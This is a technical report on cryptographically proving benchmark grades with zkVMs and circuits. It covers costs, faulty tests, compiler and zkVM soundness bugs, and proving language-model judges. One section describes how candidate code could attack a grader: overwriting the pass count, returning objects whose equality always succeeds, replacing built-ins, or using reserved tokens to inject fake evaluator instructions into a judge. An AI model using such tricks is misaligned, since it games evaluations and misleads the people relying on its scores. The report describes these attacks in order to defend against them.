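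An interpreter can enforce a time limit by counting the operations it performs for the candidate's code, stopping at a number fixed in the committed grader, and recording "timed out". RISC Zero also has a profiling function that returns the number of cycles so far, but a grader should rely on it only if the proof constrains the value. Otherwise, a developer that wants a low score could supply a large number and make a correct answer time out.

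Evaluators can't simply convert a time limit into an instruction limit, because the relative speeds of operations differ between ordinary processors and zkVMs. Fetching a value from main memory takes 100 to 150 cycles on an ordinary processor, but usually one in RISC Zero's zkVM. Division takes 15 to 40 times as long as addition on ordinary hardware, but only twice as long in the zkVM. An instruction limit is therefore easier to meet for an answer that mostly waits for memory, and harder for one that relies on floating point. Evaluators should first run the reference solutions in the zkVM, then set each limit at several times what they need.

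Answers that time out take the developer the most work to prove, because the proof covers every instruction up to the limit. An answer that fails quickly takes much less. If the item requires every test to pass, the host can save more work by passing the guest the number of a failing test, so that the guest runs only that one. The developer can't abuse this hint, because the guest still runs the test and confirms that it fails. In the example, the guest would run test 3 and skip the other three.

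### Keeping the tests apart from the candidate's code

A developer could train its model to write code that attacks the grader, and if the answers are hidden, nobody would see it. A model might also learn such attacks without anyone intending it. Ordinary graders run the code in a separate process or container, but a zkVM usually lacks this separation. Programs that use *ZeroOS*, for example, share one memory space with it.

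A compiled answer that shares memory with the tests could read the expected values or overwrite the pass count. It could also call the zkVM directly. RISC Zero's halt operation sets the guest's output and ends the run, so an answer containing a few machine instructions could set the output to "4 of 4" and stop before the first test. Another operation receives data from the host, which the developer controls, so the answer could use it to get the expected results from the developer.

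A correct interpreter blocks these attacks, because Python code can't issue machine instructions unless a library lets it. The evaluator should remove any library that gives access to raw memory or to the host. But Python code can still interfere with other Python code. Many tests check equality, as in `second([7]) == None`, and an answer can pass every such test by returning an object whose `__eq__` method always returns `True`.

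The harness can prevent this by comparing the returned value with the expected value in Rust instead of Python. The Rust code accepts only plain types, such as numbers, strings and lists. The expected values never enter the interpreter, so the candidate's code can't look for them there. Each test should also start with a clean interpreter, since an answer could otherwise replace Python's `sorted` function during test 1 and affect later tests.

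Evaluators who want a stronger barrier can use two guests. One runs the candidate's code on the test inputs and commits to the outputs, and the other holds the expected values and compares the outputs with them. The candidate's code then never shares memory with the expected values. The developer has to make two proofs per item and link them with another shared commitment, and the first guest still has to block the code's access to the host.

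### Proving time for HumanEval

Proving time is roughly the number of cycles divided by the number the prover can handle per second. For each item, a Python grader uses cycles for starting the interpreter and for hashing and running the tests.

Starting the interpreter can take longer than running a short test. *Run Python*, a guide to running Python in WebAssembly, gives about 100 milliseconds for a tiny script on an ordinary computer, mostly spent importing the standard library. At three billion instructions per second, that is 300 million instructions. A grader with a smaller library should need fewer, so suppose that starting takes 100 million cycles and the rest takes 10 million. HumanEval has 164 items, so the whole test takes

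164 × 110 million ≈ 18 billion cycles.

For comparison, if the compiled design takes 1 million cycles per item, excluding the proof of compilation, the total is 164 million cycles. The per-item counts are estimates, not measurements, and the totals are proportional to them.

BlockEden.xyz's *ZKsync Airbender zkVM* (2026) gives the speeds for Airbender, SP1 Turbo and RISC Zero on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and for Airbender on an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU. *vApps* gives the range for compressed SP1 proofs. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* gives Jolt's speed on a laptop processor, and The Quantum Insider's *a16z Crypto Rebuilds Jolt Proof System With Post-Quantum Security And Faster Performance* gives its speed on an Apple GPU.

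| System and hardware | Million cycles per second | Interpreter, 18 billion cycles | Compiled guests, 164 million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero, H100 | 1.1 | 4.6 hours | 2.5 minutes |
| SP1 Turbo, H100 | 3.45 | 1.5 hours | 48 seconds |
| SP1 in 2025, RTX 4090, compressed proofs | 1.4 to 1.9 | 2.6 to 3.7 hours | 1.4 to 2 minutes |
| Airbender, RTX 4090 | 9.7 | 31 minutes | 17 seconds |
| Airbender, H100 | 21.8 | 14 minutes | 8 seconds |
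| Lattice Jolt, laptop processor | Over 2 | 2.5 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| Lattice Jolt, Apple GPU | Over 10 | 30 minutes | 16 seconds |

The times in the last column are probably too short, because every proof has some fixed overhead that matters more for small programs.

The speeds aren't strictly comparable. Most come from the companies that build the systems. ZKsync, the project behind Airbender, compared Airbender with RISC Zero and SP1 Turbo on a Fibonacci program, which uses little memory, while a Python interpreter constantly reads and writes scattered parts of memory. The instruction sets also differ. Jolt runs 64-bit instructions, so some of its cycles do more work than a 32-bit cycle.

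Compressing a proof adds to the proving time. A zkVM splits a long run into shards, proves them in parallel, and can then compress the proofs by combining them into a single small one. In *vApps*, the uncompressed proof of a 278-million-cycle program took 89 seconds and was 346 megabytes. Compression reduced it to 1.5 megabytes but raised the time to 146 seconds. A grader proof that goes inside an outer proof needs this step, so the times that include compression are the relevant ones. Airbender takes about 35 seconds to prove an Ethereum block on one H100, and 17 seconds without combining the proofs.

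Newer versions are faster than those in the table. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube* reports up to five times the speed of SP1 Turbo on compute-heavy programs, and at that speed the interpreter would take about 18 minutes on an H100. Most recent results, though, are for Ethereum blocks. Axiom says that OpenVM 2.1 Preview proves a block in 2.4 seconds on average with 16 GPUs, and Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports times under 12 seconds for 99.7% of blocks. The Block reports that a block takes over 600 million cycles, so OpenVM's figure might correspond to about 16 million cycles per second per GPU. Proving a Python grader would probably be slower, because much of the work in an Ethereum block is cryptography, for which zkVMs have dedicated circuits.

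Evaluators can avoid most of the start-up work. RISC Zero's image ID covers all of memory at the start, so the evaluator could publish an image in which the interpreter has already started. The guest would then load only the parts of the image it uses. According to RISC Zero, loading takes about 1,130 cycles per kilobyte on average, which is roughly 6 million cycles for a 5-megabyte interpreter. The total for HumanEval would fall from 18 billion to about 2.6 billion cycles, and RISC Zero's proving time would fall from 4.6 hours to about 40 minutes. Proving would take somewhat longer in practice, because the guest has to reload its memory in each shard. Readers would also have to recreate the image to check its identifier.

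Timeouts, however, increase the total. With a limit of one billion cycles, proving an endless loop takes nearly five minutes at SP1 Turbo's speed. If 16 of the 164 answers time out, the total rises from 18 billion to 32 billion cycles.

An item of 110 million cycles takes about 32 seconds to prove on SP1 Turbo, not far below Liang and colleagues' estimates for proving a small model's run. Proving the unit tests can therefore take nearly as long as proving the run of a small model, but for larger models, proving the model's run takes most of the time. By these estimates, the execution step that South and colleagues left unproved in 2024 would take minutes or hours to prove for all of HumanEval.

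### Whole repositories

SWE-bench items are much larger. Each comes from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. The model has to change the project's code, and the grader runs tests connected with the actual fix. The grader needs the whole project, its installed libraries, a file system and a test runner that may start other programs, all normally kept in a Linux container.

If the tests for one item run for a minute on an ordinary processor core, they execute about 180 billion instructions, ten times the total for the whole of HumanEval. Proving that run would take 2.3 hours at Airbender's H100 speed and 14.5 hours at SP1 Turbo's speed. For 500 such items, one GPU would need about 48 days at the faster speed and 300 days at the slower one. Many GPUs can share the work, because the items are independent and a zkVM can also split each run into shards.

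Getting the software to run in a zkVM is a bigger obstacle than proving time. If a project uses NumPy, the developer must compile NumPy's C code and its dependencies for the zkVM. Tests that use threads or the network need changes, and a changed test is no longer quite the official benchmark. The amount of data is easier to handle. RISC Zero recommends loading a large input in pieces from a Merkle tree when the guest program needs only part of it, and a grader could load a repository's files this way as the tests open them. The developer would still have to prove the execution of the interpreter, the test runner and a good part of the project's own code for each item.

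### A proved pass on a faulty test

A proved pass means that the committed code gave the expected results on the committed tests, not that the code is correct. If the evaluator in the first example had written only tests 1 and 2, the faulty function would have received a perfect score and a valid proof.

Tests can also reject correct code, which is common even in well-known benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of 500 SWE-bench items. The audit covered 138 items that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 items, or 16% of the whole set, even if every other item is sound. The rate is likely lower among the other items, which models failed less often. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken.

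If no correct answer can pass a broken task, a perfect programmer would score about 70% on SWE-bench Pro, and a proof of that score would not reveal the broken tasks. A higher score could reflect memorization rather than better programming. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems in training. If a test requires a function name that the bug report never mentions, a model that remembers the original fix can pass while a better programmer fails, and the proofs of both results would be equally valid.

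People usually find faulty tests by reading the answers that failed. When the answers are secret, an auditor can read a random sample, as with exact-match graders. The sample should include some passing answers, to catch tests that are too weak.

After the evaluator repairs the tests, the developer only has to prove the new grader's run on the same committed answers, without running the model again. The model proofs show which answers the model gave, and they don't depend on the tests as long as the questions have a separate commitment. The developer can't adapt the answers to the repaired tests, because it committed to them before the repair.

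## Software faults that can certify a wrong grade

Good tests can still produce a wrong grade if the software that runs them is faulty. An evaluator starts with a rule, such as "take the last number and compare it with the reference", and somebody translates that rule into constraints or machine code. The proof covers only the translation, so if the translation differs from the rule, a developer can have a valid proof of a wrong grade.

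A proof can certify a wrong grade if a circuit lacks a constraint, a compiler turns a correct grader into incorrect machine code, or a zkVM accepts a run its processor could never produce.

### A missing constraint

The is-zero test derives the score s from the difference d between the answer and the reference, using two constraints, s = 1 − d·w and s·d = 0. The prover supplies w. Coglio, McCarthy and Smith (2023) use the same pair as an early example in *Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits* and remark that even circuits this small take some thought to understand.

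If the author forgets the second constraint, a wrong answer can earn any score in the field. For example, in a field with only seven elements, the prover can pick any w from 0 to 6. For a wrong answer with d = 3, s = 1 − 3w then gives 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 0 and 4. In a field of realistic size, the developer could award a wrong answer 50 points on an item worth one. If the author forgets the first constraint instead, a wrong answer still scores 0, but a right answer can earn any score, because d is 0 and anything times zero is zero.

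Ordinary testing won't find either mistake. The grader's software calculates w correctly, so every test answer gets the right score, and the mistake shows up only when someone supplies an incorrect w. The regular-expression circuits that let a prover choose among several matches have the same weakness. Wen and colleagues collected 37 known bugs in zkVMs, and 28 of them were missing or weak constraints, none of which could be found by comparing the machines' results with those of a correct processor.

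A circuit can also be too strict. Coglio and colleagues call a circuit correct only if every solution meets the specification and everything the specification allows has a solution. The first condition isn't enough, because a circuit with no solutions would meet it. An exact-match circuit with room for 32 bytes and no rule for longer answers is too strict. If a model gives a 40-byte answer, the developer can't prove its score and so can't prove the total.

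One extra constraint per item limits the damage from a faulty grader. If the circuit that adds up the scores also requires s(1 − s) = 0 for each score s, every score must be 0 or 1, so a forged grade can change the total by at most one point.

### A compiler that changes the grader

Guest programs are usually written in Rust, whose compiler leaves most optimisation to LLVM, a toolkit that many compilers share. A miscompilation is a compiler bug that produces wrong machine code without an error message. It can harm an honest developer who runs the published grader, gets a wrong grade and proves it.

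Tan and colleagues collected 88 known miscompilations, 28 from Rust's bug reports and 60 from LLVM's, each with a short Rust program that triggers it. For each bug, they made two compilers that were identical except that one had the fix, built the program with both, and ran both builds on SP1 and Jolt. The faulty compiler made the guest commit a wrong output for 48 of the 88 bugs on SP1 and 46 on Jolt. They compared outputs without generating proofs, because a zkVM proves whatever run its executor performed, and the proofs they generated in early experiments always matched the executor.

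Another nine bugs made the guest crash, hang or run out of memory on SP1, which would leave a grader with no result to prove. Most of the bugs with no effect depended on features that the zkVM's instruction set lacks, such as vector or floating-point instructions.

Those test programs exist to trigger bugs, and real programs seldom do. Tan and colleagues also built 13 existing guest programs, from ten SP1 projects, with the faulty and fixed compilers for the 48 bugs. Of the 624 combinations, 552 could be built:

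| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| The two binaries were identical, byte for byte | 447 |
| The binaries had the same code in a different layout | 9 |
| The code differed, but the outputs agreed on every input they ran | 96 |

Identical binaries settle the question for every possible input. The 96 combinations with different code are weaker evidence, because Tan and colleagues ran between 1 and 83 inputs per guest and didn't search for ones that might expose a difference. The 13 programs are also mostly blockchain software. Miscompilation happens only with particular code patterns, and a Python interpreter has far more code that could contain one than a string comparison does.

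A compiler bug can make a grader wrong by accident. Rust 1.80, which RISC Zero used to compile guests, had a bug that gave the wrong value for a true-or-false expression, and graders consist largely of such expressions. Tan and colleagues also found that a contributor can deliberately expose known compiler bugs with changes that leave the source code correct, so evaluators who accept outside contributions to a grader can't rely on reading the source.

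### A zkVM that accepts an invalid run

Even if the binary is correct, a fault in the zkVM can certify a wrong grade. *ARGUZZ* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) reports that RISC Zero versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 would accept a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. A missing constraint let a dishonest prover use the first number in place of the second, so the machine calculated the remainder of 7 divided by 7.

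The gap in RISC Zero affected every instruction that reads two registers and writes to a third, including the subtraction that a unit-test grader can use to compare the returned and expected values. If the code returned 3 and the right answer was 4, a prover could apparently have claimed that 3 − 3 = 0 and turned the fail into a pass. RISC Zero, which had already been through security audits, paid a $50,000 bounty for the report and fixed the gap in version 2.1.0.

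Three studies have tested zkVMs automatically. A soundness bug lets the verifier accept an invalid run, and a completeness bug stops an honest prover from proving a valid one.

| Study | zkVMs tested | New bugs | Kind | Fixes at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochrainer and colleagues | RISC Zero, Nexus, Jolt, SP1, OpenVM, Pico | 11, in three zkVMs | 3 soundness, 8 completeness | 10 fixed |
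| *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* | Pico, SP1, Sphinx, Valida, Ziren | 11, across all five | All soundness | 3 fixed, 3 more confirmed |
| Wen and colleagues | RISC Zero, Nexus, Jolt, SP1, OpenVM, Pico | 14, in four zkVMs | Both | All fixed |

Hochrainer and colleagues' tool generates random programs that calculate the same thing in several ways and report success only if the results agree. It then tampers with one instruction inside the prover. If the program reports a mismatch and the verifier still accepts the proof, the zkVM has a soundness bug.

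Wen and colleagues test the places where circuits tend to go wrong. They list 60 conditions, such as a number crossing a byte boundary, write programs that trigger them, and alter the record of the run where each condition occurs. A known bug in OpenVM shows why this helps. OpenVM splits the constant in an instruction into two parts, so that constant = low + 256 × high. The 12-bit code for −1 is 4,095, which gives low = 255 and high = 15. The circuit didn't check that high was below 16, so a prover could set high to 31 and calculate with 8,191 instead.

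They also found the same mistake in Pico, OpenVM and RISC Zero, whose code bases are unrelated. RISC-V has a register that must always hold zero, and all three zkVMs had some way to overwrite it. Compilers use that register constantly, for example to start a counter at 0, so a prover who could change it might start a grader's pass count above 0.

*Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* searches for a second valid trace of the same program on the same input, because a correct circuit should allow exactly one. In Valida, it found that a prover could pass off an empty run as a complete one, or stop a program at any point. Four of its 11 findings matter less because they require a malformed program that compilers wouldn't normally produce.

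Each new tool has found bugs that earlier ones missed. When the branch-and-bound study ran Hochrainer and colleagues' tool for six hours on each of its five zkVMs, the tool detected none of the 11 bugs. Wen and colleagues found new bugs in OpenVM and Pico, where Hochrainer and colleagues had found none. Wen and colleagues' tool detected 25 of the 37 known bugs, but only two of the nine in SP1. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that a zkVM has no soundness bugs.

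A published score should include the zkVM version used to prove the grading, so that readers know which scores to doubt when someone reports a bug. The developer then only has to prove the grading again, as after a repair to the tests.

### Proving that the circuit is right

Formal verification covers all of a circuit's behaviour, while testing only samples it. It requires a precise specification, such as "s is 1 if the strings are equal and 0 otherwise", and a mathematical proof that the circuit's solutions are exactly the cases the specification allows. Coglio and colleagues did this with ACL2, software that checks each step of such a proof, and found two bugs in a library that developers use to build circuits.

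Verifying a circuit is manageable when it consists of a few repeated pieces. An exact-match grader is mostly copies of the same table lookup and fingerprint step, so an author can verify each piece once and then how the pieces fit together. Coglio and colleagues designed a way of writing circuits that keeps this structure, because the usual libraries flatten a circuit into one long list.

A zkVM has hundreds of thousands of constraints. The branch-and-bound study's automatic method could certify 61 of 127 instruction types, and only for the inputs it tried. Division and some memory writes took too long to certify, and the study left out the tables that connect instructions. Researchers have verified parts of Jolt and of another zkVM, Cairo, with more manual methods, but an expert must write new proofs whenever the design changes.

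Verifying a circuit also doesn't show that its specification is sensible. A verified circuit that ignores capital letters is still a bad grader for chemistry. Verification doesn't cover the underlying proof system either. Tan and colleagues cite the Payy protocol, which lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal in September 2026 even though its circuit was correct. The bug was in the proof system behind Noir, the language used for the fastest regular-expression circuits.

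### Publishing and rebuilding the grader

Readers can recompute a guest program's identifier from its source only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always compiles to the same bytes. The evaluator should therefore publish the source, the binary and the exact compiler version.

Every reader who rebuilds with the same faulty compiler gets the same faulty binary, so rebuilding doesn't catch a miscompilation. Pinning the compiler version can also keep a bug in use after it has been fixed. SP1 version 4, for example, ships a compiler with a known miscompilation that LLVM has since fixed. Tan and colleagues recommend building with the official compiler and again with one that includes recent fixes. Their results suggest that the binaries will usually match, so a difference is worth investigating.

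Readers can also test the binary directly by running it in the zkVM without making a proof, giving it their own answers, and comparing its grades with the ordinary grader's. This is quick, and for a four-letter pattern match they could try nearly every kind of reply that matters. But a Python interpreter can run any program, so no set of tests comes close to covering it.

Short graders can also be compiled without LLVM's optimisations, which contain most of its bugs. Tan and colleagues say that turning optimisation off would make real guests too slow to prove. But a string matcher might take 100,000 cycles, and even if it took ten times as many without optimisation, RISC Zero could prove it in about a second on an H100.

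There is no verified compiler for Rust, but Tan and colleagues suggest translation validation, which checks that one binary matches its source. This suits a guest that rarely changes, such as an interpreter that grades every answer, but not a design with a new binary for each answer.

### Proving the grade in two systems

A developer can also prove the same grade in two proof systems built by different teams. The outer proof checks that both give the same score for the same committed answer, so a false grade has to pass both.

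Using two zkVMs gives less protection than it seems to. All 46 compiler bugs that gave wrong outputs on Jolt also gave wrong outputs on SP1, because both rely on the same Rust and LLVM code. Separate teams can also make the same error in their circuits, as happened with the zero-register mistake. Pairing a hand-written circuit with a zkVM guest is better because they share neither a compiler nor constraints.

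For a string or pattern match, the second proof adds little to the compute needed to prove the model's answer. Graders that run code are harder to duplicate. Nobody is likely to write a circuit for Python by hand, so the developer would have to use two zkVMs. Running the Python grader on both SP1 Turbo and RISC Zero would take about six hours on one H100, based on the earlier estimate for HumanEval.

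### Re-grading a sample

Without knowing which part of the software to suspect, the auditor can also find software faults using the random sample that shows how often a strict matcher rejects correct answers. The developer has to commit to each item's score as well as its answer. The auditor then grades the opened answers with the ordinary software and compares the results with the committed scores. Any mismatch needs an explanation, though the cause may be harmless, such as a rounding difference at the edge of a numeric tolerance.

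Suppose 50 of 1,000 grades are wrong. A random sample of 60 has about a 4% chance of missing all of them. If only five are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 73%. A sample of this size will therefore usually catch a fault that moves the score by five percentage points, but will usually miss one that moves it by half a point.

This only works if each item can add at most one point. If a missing constraint let the developer award 50 points to a single wrong answer, that item would raise the score by five percentage points, and the sample would miss it 94% of the time. The sum should therefore include a check that each score is 0 or 1, even if the grader already appears to guarantee it.

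The size of the grader matters little to the auditor, who only has to run it normally. Sampling is therefore the most useful defence for a Python interpreter, which is too large to verify formally and slow to prove twice. But sampling reveals the sampled questions and answers to the auditor, so an evaluator who wants to reuse a confidential test has to trust the auditor or retire those items.

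## Proving a language-model judge's verdict, and what it costs

A judge is also a language model, so a developer can prove its verdict with the same kind of proof used for the candidate model's answer. A string comparison adds almost nothing to the proving time, but a judge's verdict can take longer to prove than the answer being graded, because the judge must process that whole answer as well as the question and the rubric.

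### Turning a judge into a fixed function

The full statement treats the grader g as one committed function that gives one score to each answer. The name of a model doesn't define such a function. The same judge can change its verdict if someone rewords the prompt, stores the weights in a different number format or picks tokens differently. The commitment h_g therefore has to fix seven things:

| Part of the judge | What the commitment fixes | What a developer could do otherwise |
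|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every parameter of the model | Swap in a more lenient judge |
| Quantisation | The number format, scaling factors and rounding rules | Try several low-precision copies and keep the kindest |
| Tokeniser | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text | Split the answer in an unusual way that changes the verdict |
| Prompt template | The exact wording, order and chat formatting | Add "be generous" to the instructions |
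| Rubric | The marking criteria and any reference answer | Drop a criterion that the model fails |
| Decoding rule | How the judge picks each token, what happens in a tie, and the maximum length | Re-run the judge until it passes the answer |
| Verdict parser | The pattern, which match counts, and the score for an unreadable verdict | Take a letter from the middle of the judge's discussion |

If each item has its own rubric, the rubrics belong with the items under h_D. The evaluator can also commit to the parts separately and hash the commitments together, so that it can publish the template and the parser without opening the rest.

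Tokenisation causes more trouble for the judge than for the candidate model, because an evaluator can commit in advance to the tokens of each question but not to those of an answer the candidate hasn't written yet. The proof has to show that the judge's input tokens spell the committed answer and are the ones the judge's tokeniser would produce. The easiest way is probably to run the tokeniser as a guest program in a zkVM, which takes the committed answer as a private input and outputs a commitment to the judge's prompt. An 800-token answer is only a few kilobytes, so this should take seconds to prove.

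The guest program also has to treat the answer as plain text. Chat models use reserved tokens to mark where one speaker stops and another starts. If the tokeniser converts text that spells out a reserved token into the token itself, the candidate model can end its own answer and write instructions that appear to come from the evaluator. The template also needs a rule for answers that don't fit in the judge's context window, such as cutting them off after a fixed number of tokens.

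### Open and secret judges

If anyone can download the judge's weights, the developer only has to hide the answer, the verdict and the judge's intermediate values, which could reveal the answer. Readers can compute the weight commitment themselves, so they know which model graded the answer. They can also run the judge on their own answers to see how strict it is.

If the judge is secret, the proof must also hide its weights. This hardly changes the mathematics, but as with any secret grader, someone readers trust has to test the judge first, because its owner could have trained it to pass any answer containing a certain phrase.

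Whoever runs the judge needs both its weights and the candidate's answers. If the evaluator keeps the judge secret from the developer, the evaluator must either see the answers or run an encrypted protocol with the developer, like Rajore and colleagues', which is far slower than an ordinary run. If the developer holds the secret judge, it can train the candidate model to score well with that judge. An open judge avoids most of these problems if the evaluator names it only after the developer has committed to the candidate's weights.

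Some developers won't have the hardware for a large open judge. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes how a client can run an open model on two servers that must not collude, without showing them the query. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the client needs 179 megabytes of local storage instead of 140 gigabytes. The client can check the result, but in an evaluation the client is the developer, so readers would still need a proof they can check themselves.

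### Proving a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and a plain circuit would need a constraint for each one. The sum-check protocol instead lets the prover work mainly from the 34 million entries of the two matrices.

A small example shows how. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To check C, the verifier draws two random numbers, say u = 3 for the rows and v = 2 for the columns. It weights the two rows by 1 − u and u, which are −2 and 3, and the two columns by 1 − v and v, which are −1 and 2. This reduces C to one number:

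−2 · (−19 + 2·22) + 3 · (−43 + 2·50) = −50 + 171 = 121.

If C is correct, A and B must give the same number. Combining A's rows and B's columns with the same weights gives (7, 8) and (7, 9), and 7·7 + 8·9 = 121. In a large field, an incorrect C has only a negligible probability of passing this test.

The sum 7·7 + 8·9 has two terms, but for real matrices it would have thousands, and the sum-check protocol spares the verifier from adding them up. The prover draws a straight line through each pair of values. The line a(k) = 7 + k gives 7 and 8 at k = 0 and k = 1, and b(k) = 7 + 2k gives 7 and 9. The prover sends their product,

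g(k) = 2k² + 21k + 49,

and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121. Then the verifier draws a random k, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 204. The prover now has to show that a(5) · b(5) is also 204, and 12 · 17 is. A sum with 4,096 terms takes twelve rounds of this kind, since each round halves the number of terms.

At the end, the verifier needs only a(5) and b(5), which are weighted sums of the entries of A and B. The prover opens them from commitments to the two matrices. In most of the judge's matrix products, one matrix holds weights, so this step also checks that the calculation used the judge's committed weights. As with the fingerprints in an exact-match grader, a hash can supply the random numbers, so no verifier has to be present.

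### Softmax and normalisation

The attention layers of a language model decide how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. They calculate a row of scores and turn it into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

wᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

Each softmax weight depends on every score in its row, so no lookup table could list every possible input. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) avoids this problem by subtracting the same number from every score in a row, which doesn't change the softmax. The prover picks the number that makes the exponentials add up to exactly 1, so each weight is the exponential of one shifted score, with no division needed.

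For scores of 2 and 1, the prover subtracts about 2.313, which leaves −0.313 and −1.313. Their exponentials are 0.731 and 0.269, the correct softmax weights. The prover doesn't have to prove how it found 2.313, because the circuit can confirm the number by checking that the weights add up to 1. Subtracting a larger number would make every weight too small, and subtracting a smaller one would make every weight too big, so the sum would not be 1.

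A table of exponentials would still need a row for every possible value, so Sun and colleagues split each value into digits:

e^(−1.313) = e^(−1) · e^(−0.3) · e^(−0.01) · e^(−0.003).

With four decimal digits, four tables of ten rows replace one table of 10,000. A lookup argument like the one for normalising characters shows that each factor is in its table.

With three decimal places, the weights in the example add up to 1.0003, so the check has to allow for rounding. The rounding rule must be exact, because if two neighbouring shifts both pass, the prover can choose between them and slightly change the judge's scores, which could decide a close verdict.

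Models also rescale the numbers between layers to keep them in a steady range. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a list of numbers by the square root of their average square. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the circuit adds up the squares with ordinary constraints, then looks up one over the square root in a table of 65,536 rows. *NanoZK* uses tables of the same size for softmax exponentials and activation functions. The tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001 across six combinations of model and dataset.

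### One pass over the finished verdict

Suppose the judge's prompt has 1,100 tokens and its verdict has 200. If a developer proved a separate pass through the model for each verdict token, the passes would cover 1,100 tokens, then 1,101, and so on up to 1,299, for a total of about 240,000. Ordinary inference software avoids most of this work by keeping earlier results in memory. But Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepProve* that a circuit for this generation loop must either grow with the square of the text's length or include constraints for the memory that take a lot of computation to prove.

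Gailly and colleagues instead prove that the finished text is correct. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) does the same and explains why one pass is enough. A language model's scores at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the developer runs the judge once over the finished prompt and verdict, the scores at position 1,100 are therefore the same as when the judge was about to write its first verdict token, and the same is true at every later position. One pass covers 1,299 tokens, 185 times fewer than the separate passes combined.

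The circuit then checks that each verdict token is the one with the highest score at the position before it. Provided the decoding rule settles ties, the prompt determines the first token, the prompt and that token determine the second, and so on to the end marker. Each answer therefore has only one valid verdict, and the developer can't prove a fail for an answer that the judge passed, or a pass for one it failed.

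Wang and colleagues had to change the quantisation to make this work. Many systems choose the rounding scale from the numbers being rounded. If that scale depends on the whole text, adding the last verdict token can change the rounding for the first verdict token, so that the single pass no longer matches the judge's original computation. Wang and colleagues derive the scale from the weights alone, so it's the same for every input.

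### From single tokens to whole verdicts

Sun and colleagues reported the first proofs for models that could serve as judges. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, their system took 1 to 15 minutes per proof on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. The proofs were under 200 kilobytes and took 1 to 3 seconds to verify. A year later, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an inference of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, 185 times as fast as the earlier system ZKML.

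Later papers describe both systems as incomplete. Gailly and colleagues call zkGPT a partial implementation for a single token, and Wang and colleagues write that earlier systems covered only the transformer's computation, not the steps before and after it. The missing steps matter for a judge because, if a proof stops at the model's scores for possible next tokens, the developer can still choose which token to report, and so choose the grade.

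NanoZK splits the model into layers and proves each one separately, using a chain of hashes to show that each layer starts from the previous layer's output. Separate proofs need less memory and can run in parallel. Wang measured complete transformer blocks, each with an attention layer and the layer that follows it, on one Intel processor with 64 gigabytes of memory. The largest block handled lists of 128 numbers and took 94 seconds to prove. GPT-2 uses lists of 768 numbers, and Wang projects that proving it on a GPU would take 68 seconds per block, or about 14 minutes for all twelve blocks in sequence. Models that can mark essays use lists of several thousand numbers, so these measurements give little indication of how long it would take to prove a real judge's verdict.

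In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) split the work further, into reusable proofs for single operations that developers can combine for different architectures. They tested single operations, layers and whole models, and report smaller proofs and faster verification than earlier work. Their proofs are non-interactive, so a developer can publish them for anyone to check.

DeepProve was the first of these systems to prove every token of a reply. It proves GPT-2 at about 174 tokens a minute and Gemma 3, an open model from Google, at 86. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues say the proving is 20 to 60 times as fast as in previous systems. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. The code is public, and its repository also lists Llama 2 as working. The headline rates are reported without the hardware or the size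 of the Gemma 3 model, which Google publishes in versions from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

zkAgent has a different purpose, which is to prove everything an AI agent did, including its use of tools. Tool results enter through zkVM proofs or through zkTLS, a method for proving that data came from a particular website. Wang and colleagues proved a 512-token GPT-2 transcript at 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in total, and verified it in 0.42 seconds. They put the speedup over zkGPT at 767 times, which implies nearly two days for zkGPT on the same text. A complete run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to prove. An evaluator could use the same design for a judge that runs code or looks things up before marking. As with DeepProve, the headline figures don't specify the hardware.

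### The August and November provers

In August 2026, an Israeli start-up called Attestable announced much higher speeds for a much larger model. Former StarkWare engineers helped found the company in July 2025, according to Globes' *Former SSI engineer founds AI startup in Tel Aviv*; StarkWare builds proof systems for blockchains. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an analysis by an Italian IT company, compares Attestable's launch announcement with its technical post. The announcement presented practical zero-knowledge proofs as a solved problem. The technical post reported alpha results for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, on one H100:

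- 53 tokens a second on a single text of 16,000 tokens, the longest that the prover accepts
- 77 tokens a second on a batch of four texts of 4,000 tokens
- proofs of 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes, which take 157 to 648 milliseconds to verify

The prover rounds matrix products to 8-bit integers. The post doesn't name the proof system or give a soundness analysis, total proving time or memory requirement. On 12 August, noze found nothing public that would let outsiders repeat the benchmarks. Attestable still hadn't released its code in November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which draws on a technical report by Anthropic. The speeds are plausible, since Anthropic has published a faster prover, but a reader who received an Attestable proof today couldn't judge whether it was sound.

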